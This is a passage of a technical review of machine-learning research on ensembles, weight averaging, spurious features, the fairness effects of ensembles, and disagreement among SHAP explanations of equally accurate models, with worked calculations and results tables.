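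Take a classifier with two true features and three spurious ones. It is certainly wrong if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which has probability 2q³. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the correct class ties with a wrong one. This has probability 6q³, and the classifier guesses wrong half the time. Its total error is therefore 5q³. Now average it with a classifier that uses two other true features and three other spurious ones. The same kind of counting gives an error of 6q⁵ + 17q⁶. For p = 0.9, averaging cuts the error from 13.5% to 2.7%. Lin and colleagues' simulations gave 13.4% and 2.6%. (Their printed formula for the single classifier gives only 8.1%, which seems to be a slip.)

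For larger numbers of features, they approximate accuracy by a function that increases with

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

where n_v is the number of true features a classifier uses and n_s the number of spurious ones. If two classifiers have the same n_v and n_s, and a share s of their spurious features is the same, their formula implies that averaging multiplies t by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s}}$$

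In this model, the factor is about 1.41 when the two classifiers share no spurious features and 1 when they share all of them, which means averaging gives no benefit.

Averaging can also lower accuracy if one member is much worse. Suppose a classifier uses five true and 20 spurious features and p = 0.9, so that t ≈ 1.57. Averaging it with one that uses 20 other spurious features and no true ones lowers t to 1.42. But if the added classifier also uses one new true feature, t rises slightly, to 1.58.

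### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Lin and colleagues developed this theory to explain a puzzling result on real images. The existing method WiSE-FT starts with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. It fine-tunes a copy on ImageNet, then averages the two networks' weights to make a single network. On five variants of ImageNet, including sketches and objects in unusual settings, the averaged network correctly classified many images that both CLIP and the fine-tuned copy got wrong. Both were right and the averaged network wrong on only about 0.5% of images. Heat maps suggested that CLIP and the fine-tuned copy used different parts of the images and that the averaged network used more of those parts.

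Weight averaging works here because both parents started from the same pretrained network. It usually fails for networks trained separately. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) shows this with five networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The networks had an average accuracy of 73.4%. Averaging their outputs raised this to 78.2%, but averaging their weights lowered it by about 68 points. One reason is that two networks can compute similar functions with their neurons in a different order, so averaging the weights mixes unrelated neurons. When the five networks shared an early part of their training, averaging the weights did no harm, but averaging the outputs reached only 75.9% because the shared start had made the networks more alike.

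In Lin and colleagues' theory, weight averaging also emphasises the features that the parent models share. A shared feature counts twice as much as one that only one parent uses when outputs are averaged, and four times as much when weights are averaged. This is useful if the parents share mostly true features, but would be harmful if they shared mostly spurious ones. In a simulation, two classifiers shared four of their five true features but only one of their 20 spurious ones. Each was about 94% accurate. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 98.9%, and averaging their weights raised it to 99.9%.

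Averaging also requires the members to be similarly confident. In the dog example, suppose that fine-tuning triples the scores of the model that uses fur. The average becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), and the answer is "camel". The actual fine-tuned CLIP network was overconfident on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photos, where its average confidence was over 70% but its accuracy was only 37%.

Lin and colleagues therefore changed the fine-tuning to discourage extreme confidence. Their method, BANG, replaces the usual target probability of 1 with a lower value and trains on blends of two images.

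| Model | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Weights of these two averaged (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| CLIP with the changed fine-tuning | 82.9% | 56.6% |
| Weights of this and the original averaged (BANG) | 81.6% | 64.9% |

BANG gains 1.9 points over WiSE-FT on the variants. The changed fine-tuning also produces a better parent (56.6% against 53.8%), which could explain the gain even if confidence played no role. To check this, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned network and divided its weights by a constant, which makes it less confident. Averaging then did nearly as well as BANG, so most of the gain probably comes from balancing confidence.

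### A test with 32 spurious colours

The ImageNet results are consistent with the theory, but nobody knows exactly which spurious concepts CLIP uses. Lin and colleagues therefore built MultiColorMNIST, in which each image shows a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. The colour of every patch indicates the digit perfectly in training, but in testing each patch independently has a probability p of taking a random colour. In the control, SingleColorMNIST, all the patches repeat the same information, so there is only one spurious concept. The networks differ only in their random starting weights, and the table shows the accuracy of their averaged outputs.

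| p | 32 concepts: one network | Two networks | 16 networks | One concept: one network | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Averaging helps when there are 32 concepts, because each network relies on a different subset of the patches, but it has no effect when there is only one. Random seeds are enough to produce variety here because the 32 shortcuts are equally easy to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that nearly every random start leads to the same answer when one shortcut is easier than the true rule.

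The control networks apparently ignore the shape of the digit. A classifier that uses only colour is right whenever the colour hasn't changed and one time in ten when it has, so its accuracy is 1 − p + p/10. This formula gives 37%, 28% and 19%, almost exactly the measured figures. If the networks in the main test also ignore shape, their gains come entirely from combining spurious concepts. Those gains could be large. By a rough calculation, a rule that counted all 32 patches equally would be right about 90% of the time at p = 0.8, although each patch indicates the correct digit only 28% of the time.

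### When averaging can't help

With only two classes, averaging the outputs of two wrong models never gives the right answer, because each model gives the correct class a probability below one half, so the average is also below one half. The same is true for any number of members and any weighting. The effect in the dog example therefore can't occur on Waterbirds, CelebA or Camelyon17, which all have two classes. Averaging outputs can help there only if at least one member is right. For example, if one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6. Averaging the models' weights doesn't have this limit, because the new network's output isn't generally the average of the original models' outputs.

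The benefit also depends on the members failing separately. Suppose each member fails on 30% of photos and the set decides by majority vote. If three members fail independently, at least two of them fail with probability

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

With eleven independent members, the failure rate is about 8%. If the members always fail together, it stays at 30% no matter how many there are. The middle row of the table assumes that a common cause makes the members succeed or fail together in half of all cases, and that they are independent in the rest.

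| How the members fail | Three members | Eleven members |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| Together in half of all cases | 25.8% | 18.9% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% |

In the middle row, even an ensemble with an unlimited number of members would fail 15% of the time. In a two-class task, voting increases the failure rate if a shift is severe enough that each member fails on 70% of photos. An ensemble of eleven independent members would then fail on 92%.

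In real data, spurious concepts often fail together. A new hospital may have a different scanner, different staining and different patients. A photo of a waterbird on a lawn lacks water, reeds and reflections, so three models that each rely on one of these are likely to make the same mistake, and averaging them helps less than if they failed independently. The independent colour patches are therefore the best case for averaging. Lin and colleagues judge averaging by expected accuracy over many possible shifts, and acknowledge that an average that still relies on spurious features can fail in the worst case.

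There is also a theoretical argument for relying on fewer concepts. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a rule that depends on few features generalizes to new conditions if the training and test data overlap sufficiently on both the features that matter and the features the rule uses. The other features can change arbitrarily. An average of many models depends on every feature that any member uses, so the data must overlap on more features, which is harder to satisfy.

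But sparsity doesn't determine which concept to keep. On fully correlated Waterbirds photos, a rule based on water in the background is as simple as one based on the bird. The training data contain no waterbirds on land, so the overlap condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. If developers can identify the true concept, they should use it alone. Averaging is more attractive when they can't, and when there are many spurious concepts that fail for different reasons.

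### Ensembles compared with equally accurate single networks

Ensembles usually do better than their members on both ordinary and unfamiliar data, but a larger single network might do equally well on both. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ensembles are more robust than single networks that are equally accurate on ordinary data.

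Their measure is effective robustness. Across many single networks, accuracy on shifted data follows closely from accuracy on ordinary data, often along a straight line. Let β be the line fitted to the single networks. The effective robustness of a model f is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

If the line predicts 70% accuracy on shifted data and the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is five percentage points. A model can be much more accurate than another on shifted data and still have an effective robustness of zero.

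Abe and colleagues fitted the line to 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They then built ensembles of four networks with the same design but different random starts. The shifted data included CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but different photos, and ImageNetV2, a new collection made by the original ImageNet procedure. The ensembles fell on almost the same line as the single networks, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Mixing four networks of similar accuracy but different designs also produced no effective robustness.

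An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had the same average Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a shifted version of it (0.210). Both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary photos and 0.76 on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve accuracy, since training an equally good single network isn't always easy.

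WiSE-FT did gain robustness from averaging, but one of the two networks it averaged was already unusually robust. WiSE-FT's accuracy on ImageNet is almost the same as the fine-tuned network's (81.7% against 81.3%), and it scores nine points more on the variants. The original CLIP network had already scored 58.1% on the variants despite an ImageNet accuracy of only 68.3%, probably because of its pretraining on images and captions. The networks that Abe and colleagues averaged had no such advantage. Averaging seems to have preserved CLIP's robustness and combined it with what fine-tuning had added, which is valuable but doesn't show that an ensemble of ordinary networks would gain anything similar.

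### What happens when training rewards disagreement

If ordinary ensembles lack variety, an obvious remedy is to reward their members for making different predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, with six network designs, four image datasets and four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement. For standard losses, they split an ensemble's loss into two parts:

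$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = L_{\text{average member}} - D$$

D measures how much the members' predicted probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. More disagreement improves the ensemble if the members' average loss stays the same, but makes it worse if that loss rises by more than D does.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered this to 71.10%, and a strong one to 70.16%. Penalising disagreement did little harm to ensembles of large networks, 74% of which did as well as before or better. The trends were the same on a shifted version of CIFAR-10.

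Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to images that large networks already classify correctly and confidently. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can disagree only if at least one of them lowers that probability. If one lowers it to 0.2, the average drops to 0.79 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23. A training method can't restrict disagreement to the test images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, because those images aren't known during training. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they have more to gain from disagreement.

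Abe and colleagues also examined ensembles whose members vary without being less accurate. They built over 1,000 ensembles from already trained networks, mixing designs of similar quality. The mixed ensembles were slightly better than ensembles of equally good networks that shared one design, but using stronger networks helped far more. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions.

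### Why these results don't rule out diverse concepts

Both papers by Abe and colleagues measure differences in predictions, not which concepts the networks rely on. The 2023 paper explicitly leaves aside methods that encourage members to use different internal features. Networks that differed only in their random seeds may have relied on similar concepts. In Feng and colleagues' experiment on animal photos, such networks used concepts almost identically, yet they disagreed about the label more often than networks trained to use different concepts.

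Rewarding models for disagreeing on labelled training images is a poor way to get diverse concepts, because each image has only one correct label. A model that relies on the bird and a model that relies on the water can both correctly classify a duck on a pond. Rewarding disagreement would push one of them towards a wrong answer on that photo, even though they would already classify a duck on a lawn differently. DivDis and D-BAT avoid part of this problem by rewarding disagreement only on unlabelled photos, where the concepts may conflict.

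More direct evidence comes from Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, who controlled what each network could use. Some networks received only the edges in an image, which preserve shape but remove most texture. Others could combine evidence only from small patches, so they could use texture but not overall shape. All of them trained on just 100 labelled images per class. On STL-10, a set of photos in ten classes, the results for pairs were:

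| Pair of networks | Accuracy of each | Averaged | Correlation of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edge networks | 56.3% and 55.0% | 58.2% | 0.52 |
| Two patch networks | 52.0% and 50.3% | 53.4% | 0.49 |
| Edge and patch | 56.3% and 52.0% | 61.4% | 0.21 |

Averaging an edge network with a patch network helped more than averaging it with another edge network, even though the patch network was less accurate. The members of the mixed pair also disagreed more, because they used different information rather than because they were rewarded for disagreeing. The networks had so few labels that they were often wrong, which left many mistakes to correct. The result is therefore consistent with the gains Abe and colleagues found for small networks, and it may not carry over to networks that are already accurate. It also comes from ordinary test photos rather than shifted ones.

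Jain and colleagues also combined an edge network and a patch network by having them label unlabelled images for each other, then trained an ordinary network on those labels. That network reached 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.1% when two ordinary networks supplied the labels. This method worked better than averaging because the edge and patch networks could correct each other's mistakes during training.

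Averaging accurate networks can also produce large gains if their training is different enough. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 networks and found that their errors overlapped less as their training differed more. Changing the training data reduced the overlap most, and changing the random seed reduced it least. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.5% on ImageNet, and ALIGN, trained on a separate large collection of images and text, scored 75.5%. Averaging the two raised the score to 83.4%.

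Averaging helped partly because the models specialised. CLIP, for instance, was better at human-made objects, while the ResNet was better at nature. When only one of them was right, it was usually the more confident one, so averaging tended to favour the right answer. But networks such as CLIP and ALIGN had learned from far more data. These results therefore support combining models with different sources of information, and are weaker evidence about training several models to rely on different concepts in the same data.

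The diverse prototypical ensembles of To and colleagues are closer to that case, since their penalty acts on the members' prototypes and doesn't reward different predictions. On MetaShift, a dataset of animals in varied settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 83.6%, while average accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.8%. An ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers on the same features did only about as well as refitting a last layer. This fits the idea that models can differ usefully without losing accuracy, although the members also learn from extra labelled photos.

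### Unequal benefits across groups

Averaging can raise overall accuracy while helping some people more than others. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks and built ensembles of ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They tested the ensembles on 15 combinations of task and protected group, using two collections of face photos and one of chest X-rays.

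The effect was largest when the task was to judge whether a person was over or under 40. On the FairFace photos, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but it also added 2.2 points to the gap between men and women in how often the model gave the positive answer. Among people for whom the positive answer was correct, the gap widened by 1.7 points, because the ensemble recognised more of these cases among men but not among women. Women still benefited from fewer false positives, so the gap widened because of unequal gains rather than harm to women.

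Averaging doesn't always have this effect. It narrowed some gaps slightly, and on the X-rays both the gains and the changes in fairness were small. Significant changes occurred mainly where the single networks already treated the groups differently.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the effect to prediction diversity. Averaging can help a group only if the ensemble members make different predictions about it, and in the affected tasks the members differed much more for one group than for the other. To test this explanation, they built a dataset for distinguishing T-shirts from shirts. Inputs in one artificial group contained the same picture twice, while inputs in the other contained two different pictures of the same type of clothing. In the second group, some networks could rely on the upper picture and others on the lower one. Averaging improved accuracy for this group and made no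 significant difference to the other. The difference between the groups grew as the extra picture carried more information.

This experiment also shows a limit to what diverse concepts can do. If photos of one group contain several useful cues and photos of another contain only one, an ensemble has more cues to combine for the first group. Requiring the members to use different concepts could then widen the gap between the groups, although Schweighofer and colleagues didn't test ensembles trained that way.

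Giving fairer members more weight didn't reliably solve the problem, but setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked much better. Because averaging makes predicted probabilities more accurate, the best thresholds were clearer for ensembles than for single networks. On the age task, the adjusted ensemble was as fair as the average single network and kept its higher accuracy. But the adjustment requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, and some developers won't have that information or be allowed to use it.

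## Explanations of equally accurate models on tabular data

A bank that rejects a loan application by averaging several models' predictions still has to decide what to tell the applicant, because one model may have relied mainly on income and another mainly on existing debt. Researchers have measured how often equally accurate models on tabular data differ in this way, and some have tried to use the differences.

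Even nearly identical models can have very different explanations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tables of measurements, one of dried beans, one of breast tumours and one of radar signals. The networks for each table saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Müller and colleagues kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy and compared explanations only where two networks gave the same answer. The networks' predicted probabilities were almost indistinguishable, but the overlap between their most important features varied widely from pair to pair.

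Part of this variation can come from the explanation method. Exact SHAP values require a calculation for every subset of the features, so most software estimates them from a sample of subsets. Müller and colleagues found that a common default sample size was too small for many of their networks, and that some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others. They used a large sample for the comparison itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that rerunning SHAP on the same model's confident rejection of one credit applicant produced substantially different feature rankings. Before comparing two models, it therefore helps to explain one of them twice to see how much the explanations vary when the model stays the same.

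### How much data explanations need

Models may also differ because they learned from too few examples. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, tested this on five public datasets. For each, they compared 17 types of model and kept the best three. They then trained these on 16 rows and kept doubling the number until they reached the full training set. At each size they trained every model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the rows each time, and computed SHAP values on the same test data.

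They measured agreement in two ways. One was the share of top features (the top one, three or five) that two explanations have in common. The other compares all the features but gives more weight to important ones, because the order of unimportant features is mostly random. If φ_k is a model's SHAP value for feature k and m_k is the average size of that value over many examples, then

$$w_k = |\varphi_k|\, m_k, \qquad \mathrm{similarity}(f,g) = \frac{w_f \cdot w_g}{\lVert w_f\rVert\,\lVert w_g\rVert}$$

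A similarity of 1 means that two models distribute importance the same way. Both measures ignore the sign of the SHAP values, so a model in which age raises the risk and one in which age lowers it can count as agreeing perfectly.

Explanations varied widely between training runs with fewer than 128 rows and generally became more alike as rows were added. The last column of the table gives the correlation between sample size and the models' similarity to a consensus, which Poiret and colleagues defined as the three models' average SHAP values at the largest sample size.

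| Dataset | Rows | Features | Best three models | Correlation with sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18,876 | 7 | Three kinds of boosted trees | 0.77 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 16 | Naive Bayes, two discriminant analyses | 0.88 |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 20 | Gaussian process, extra trees, naive Bayes | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Diabetes | 768 | 9 | Support vector machine, extra trees, Gaussian process | 0.86 |
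| Student | 100 | 30 | Two kinds of boosted trees, one decision tree | −0.10 (not significant) |

The two exceptions are the Student and German datasets. On the Student data, the models were at least 96% accurate and their explanations agreed almost from the start, although the dataset has only 100 rows. On the German data, no model did much better than guessing, yet the explanations agreed well at the smallest sample sizes, then diverged and converged again as the sample size grew. Agreement among explanations is therefore not evidence that the models have learned anything.

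The figure of 128 rows isn't a general threshold either. Suppose two unrelated features have true correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 with the label. By a rough calculation, a sample of 16 rows puts them in the wrong order about 39% of the time, compared with about 21% for 128 rows and about 1% for 1,000 rows. If the correlations were 0.3 and 0.29, the analyst would need about a hundred times as many rows for the same reliability.

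The same calculation shows why some diversity of explanation is worthless. Two models trained on 16 rows might rank these features differently, but one ranking is wrong, and more data would correct it. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that there are two valid reasons behind the label. If the two features were interchangeable, more data would never settle their order.

The correlations are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. At the full sample size, each model is compared with a consensus to which it contributes a third, so some movement towards the consensus is built in. The three models on COMPAS are all boosted trees, which one would expect to behave alike. Poiret and colleagues also measured how stable each model's explanations were between training runs. After correction for multiple tests, stability improved significantly with sample size only on COMPAS. They didn't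 test neural networks.

### Disagreement that more data may not remove

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP feature rankings of four tree-based models and logistic regression, a linear model, on 24 datasets. It uses only the cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of the pairwise comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom a boosted-tree model and the logistic regression both rated high-risk, the most influential feature was prior convictions in the boosted-tree model and age in the logistic regression.

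Thackshanaramana argues that the gap between trees and linear models persists however much data there is, provided that the outcome depends on an interaction between features. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that borrowers default only if they have both high debt and an unstable income, and that each is true of half of all borrowers, independently of the other. A decision tree can learn this rule exactly. The best linear fit is

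$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\,\text{(high debt)} + \tfrac12\,\text{(unstable income)} - \tfrac14$$

which gives 0.75 to borrowers with both problems, 0.25 to those with one and −0.25 to those with neither. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two models give the same answer for every borrower.

Both models predict repayment for someone with high debt and a stable income. The SHAP values in the linear model are +0.25 for the debt and −0.25 for the stable income. In the tree they are +0.125 and −0.375, so the stable income matters three times as much as the debt. Each explanation is correct for its own model, and no amount of extra data would make them agree.

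The two models still don't explain equally well why people default. The tree gives this borrower a default risk of zero, which is right, and the linear model gives 25%. Anyone who compared predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would choose the tree. Differences in model quality may also explain part of the disagreement in the 24 datasets, since the tree-based models averaged 82–83% accuracy and the logistic regression only 79%. These models belong to the same Rashomon set only if the tolerance is fairly large.

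Differences in model type can't explain disagreement between two neural networks. Thackshanaramana found that 34.4% of comparisons between two neural networks fell below the 0.5 threshold, compared with 10% between two tree-based models, and acknowledges that the theory doesn't account for this. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes by training sets of 100 networks on tables with 5,000 to 7,800 rows. In each set, they varied only one thing: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the random choice of neurons to switch off during training. On these tables, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between top features the most. The researchers caution that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence that two models work differently inside.

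### Building an ensemble from groups of explanations

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, make use of differences between models' explanations. Their method, the Rashomon ensemble, trains many decision trees (100,000 in the main experiments), each on a random subset of the columns. It discards trees that perform clearly worse than a reference model and computes each remaining tree's average SHAP value for every feature. It then uses k-means clustering to group trees with similar SHAP values.

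The tree nearest the centre of each group becomes a member of the ensemble. The method improves each member by adding one column at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the ensemble's loss, as long as the member stays within its group. Finally, the members vote, or another model learns to combine their outputs.

The number of trees matters because a useful combination of columns may be rare. If a random tree has a probability P of including a particular combination, then finding it at least once with probability α takes

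$$\eta = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-P)}$$

trees. Zuin and Veloso give the example of four particular columns out of 100, with trees that use at most ten. P is then about 0.00005, and a 95% chance of success takes about 60,000 trees. One of their datasets has 903 columns. With the same limit of ten per tree, the formula gives roughly 400 million, so 100,000 trees would miss most combinations of four.

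The next table compares the ensemble with other methods on nine public datasets. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A random forest averages trees trained on random samples of the rows and columns, and CatBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees. The last column gives the share of sampled trees that were good enough to keep.

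| Dataset | Random forest | CatBoost | Best of eight competitors | Rashomon ensemble | Trees kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS (truck failures) | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.911 | 12.4% |
| Diabetes readmission | 0.599 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 17.4% |
| Heart disease | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.839 | 50.3% |
| Nursery applications | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 83.2% |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 21.5% |
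| Wine quality | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 8.9% |
| MAGIC (gamma rays) | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.848 | 19.4% |
| MADELON (artificial) | 0.694 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.746 | under 0.5% |
| Speed dating | 0.630 | 0.668 | 0.801 | 0.632 | under 0.5% |

The Rashomon ensemble beats the random forest on seven of the nine datasets. Against CatBoost, it wins on three, ties on two and loses on four. It beats the best competitor on each dataset by more than 0.005 only on APS. That comparison is harsh, because the top score among eight methods is partly due to luck. Still, choosing members for their different explanations seems to produce an ensemble that is about as good as the usual ones, but not consistently better.

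Zuin and Veloso report gains of more than 0.20 when many good models exist, but no gain over the best competitor in this table comes close to that. The figure probably comes from private data on defects in stainless steel. *Ensemble Learning through Rashomon Sets* gives an AUROC of 0.839 for that task, and a single model that used every column scored 0.62. The data covered only 122 production runs, and the later paper describes a search through more than a million models. A search that large on so few runs can easily find models that look good by chance.

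They attribute the poor results on MADELON and speed dating to a shortage of good trees, which left little variety to choose from. This is plausible for those two datasets, but on MAGIC they kept 19.4% of the trees and the ensemble still scored 0.049 below the best competitor. Apicella and colleagues also found that larger Rashomon sets don't necessarily have more varied explanations.

The best evidence that grouping by explanation helps is a test on MAGIC, in which Zuin and Veloso compared many ensembles with one reference ensemble. When they reran the full method 30 times, the ensembles had similar predictions and SHAP values each time. The results varied more when they picked a random tree from each group. When they ignored the groups and picked trees at random from the whole Rashomon set, the ensembles varied most and were significantly less accurate. However, the method as a whole did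 not do well on this dataset. The similarities are also between whole ensembles, so they show that the method is repeatable but don't measure how much the members within an ensemble differ.

### Noise, shuffled columns and new hospitals

Zuin and Veloso tested robustness on five of the datasets by adding random noise to the features or shuffling between 10% and 90% of the feature values. They plot the results without giving exact numbers, and report that the Rashomon ensemble did best in most cases, including on MAGIC.

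Neither test is much like a real distribution shift. Random noise affects each column separately, which favours averaging, as the independent colour patches did. The method also uses noisy data to choose its members, which gives it an advantage when the test adds the same kind of noise. Shuffling makes a column uninformative, whereas in a new hospital a column may start predicting the wrong diagnosis. Zuin and Veloso accept that such noise may not represent real shifts well, but say they chose it for simplicity.

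Two further tests involved real changes of setting. In one, models learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 from the records of 453 patients at one Brazilian hospital and were then tested on 4,018 patients at another. In the other, models learned to recognise Alzheimer's disease from 154 exams in a geriatrics department and were then tested on 166 exams from a neurology department. Ensemble members that had scored alike in training differed unpredictably in the new setting. A simple vote among the members did better than the best member and better than a model that had learned from the training data how to weight them. The ensemble's answer was almost always correct when nearly all the members agreed, but no better than a guess when they were evenly split.

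This is much better evidence than the noise tests, and it supports combining varied models by vote when nobody knows which of them will fail. It doesn't isolate the effect of diverse explanations, because Zuin and Veloso didn't repeat the comparison with randomly chosen trees in the new settings.

A third medical example shows how a whole set of models can share a weakness. Zuin and Veloso's group trained models to detect COVID-19 from blood counts, in which many combinations of measurements predict the diagnosis. Doctors then asked whether the models could tell COVID-19 from other respiratory infections. Models trained only on COVID-19 tests gave false alarms on 11,116 blood counts from people who had caught influenza or similar viruses in 2019. They had probably learned general signs of viral infection. Different models in the set can detect the same infection through different blood cells,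 so their SHAP rankings would look diverse even though they all made the same mistake. Adding patients with other viruses to the training data improved the results.

### Offering an expert several sets of concepts

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, presents a method that lets an expert choose the explanation. Without concept labels in the data, a concept bottleneck model has to learn its own concepts, which may mean nothing to a doctor. The method gives the expert a short, varied selection from the many sets of concepts that predict the label well. If the expert recognises only one concept, the method can keep it and search for others that complete the explanation.

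The method was tested on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, using five vital signs at 2,252 points in time. Each of five concepts recorded whether one vital sign had crossed a dangerous threshold, and a patient was labelled urgent if at least two had. Without being given these concepts, the method recovered four of the five among 20 proposals, missing the one for blood pressure. When it proposed whole sets of concepts, the correct explanation was among the first three.

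Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez involved no experts and counted a concept as found if it closely matched one of their own definitions. They had constructed the label from those five concepts, so the data were certain to contain a simple explanation in familiar terms. A real outcome such as death or readmission may have no such explanation. The experiment shows that the method can find thresholds that exist, but not that a doctor would recognise them in the list or make better decisions with them.

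Their other test used artificial points in six clusters, which a model could classify correctly with any of seven combinations of three boundaries. The best method for selecting varied proposals found six of the seven. Selection by k-means, the algorithm that Zuin and Veloso use to group explanations, found only one, although it was slightly better at finding individual boundaries. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez suspect that the centre of a k-means cluster can lie between two good explanations and match neither. Taking the most typical model from each group may therefore miss explanations that the group contains.

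### Explaining a model and explaining the world

In the artificial test, seven explanations are correct. In the hospital test, one is correct by construction, and an accurate model that uses other concepts only provides a substitute for it. Someone with real data usually doesn't know which situation applies, so the same list of conflicting explanations can mean that several are true or that none should be trusted.

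Thackshanaramana mostly rejects the idea that different models offer complementary views, because explanations are stable for some cases and not for others. When four models' rankings agreed closely on a case, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the four disagreed. Thackshanaramana argues that complementary views should produce differences spread evenly over all cases. But one would also expect disagreement to be concentrated in certain cases if the models relied on two genuine cues that usually agree. Income and savings, for example, might support the same prediction for most applicants and different predictions only for a retired person with a small pension and a large bank account.

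*Learning from learning machines* (2021) points out that explanations of this kind describe the model, not the world that produced the data. If SHAP ranks debt first in one model and income first in another, both results can therefore be right. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) says that a good explanation method should reveal differences between equally good models and give the same explanation when two models work the same way.

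A claim about prediction goes further, for example that a bank can predict defaults well without knowing income. One accurate model trained without the income column proves this for the data at hand, and another model can prove the same about debt. Both claims can be true, so here it is right to read the explanations as several true accounts. Zuin and Veloso's trees, trained on subsets of the columns, are good evidence for such claims. They are more direct than SHAP values, which only show that a model made little use of a column it had.

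SHAP values can't support the claim that debt is the most important cause of default, or that a borrower who reduced it would become a safer customer, even when every member agrees. In the chest X-rays mentioned earlier, an accurate explanation of a model that detects a collapsed lung by the drain may rank the drain as the most important feature, but doctors insert the drain because the lung has collapsed. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they give insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions. Disagreement within a Rashomon set is useful here mainly as a warning that someone with a single model could have drawn a different conclusion from the same data. Müller and colleagues add that anyone who can't train many models is very unlikely to discover all the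 possibilities.

Knowledge from outside the data can rule out some explanations. In the steel project, metallurgists found that some models implied raising the carbon content so far that the product would no longer be the same type of steel. They discarded those models and did not need to retrain, because the set already contained alternatives. The manufacturer then turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules, and Zuin and Veloso report that one type of defect fell from 49% to 3%. This tested the patterns in actual production as well as in a model. The test would have been stronger if the factory had also made some plates without the new rules during the same period, because other changes may have contributed to the fall.

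## Reward models that score alike in testing and differ in use

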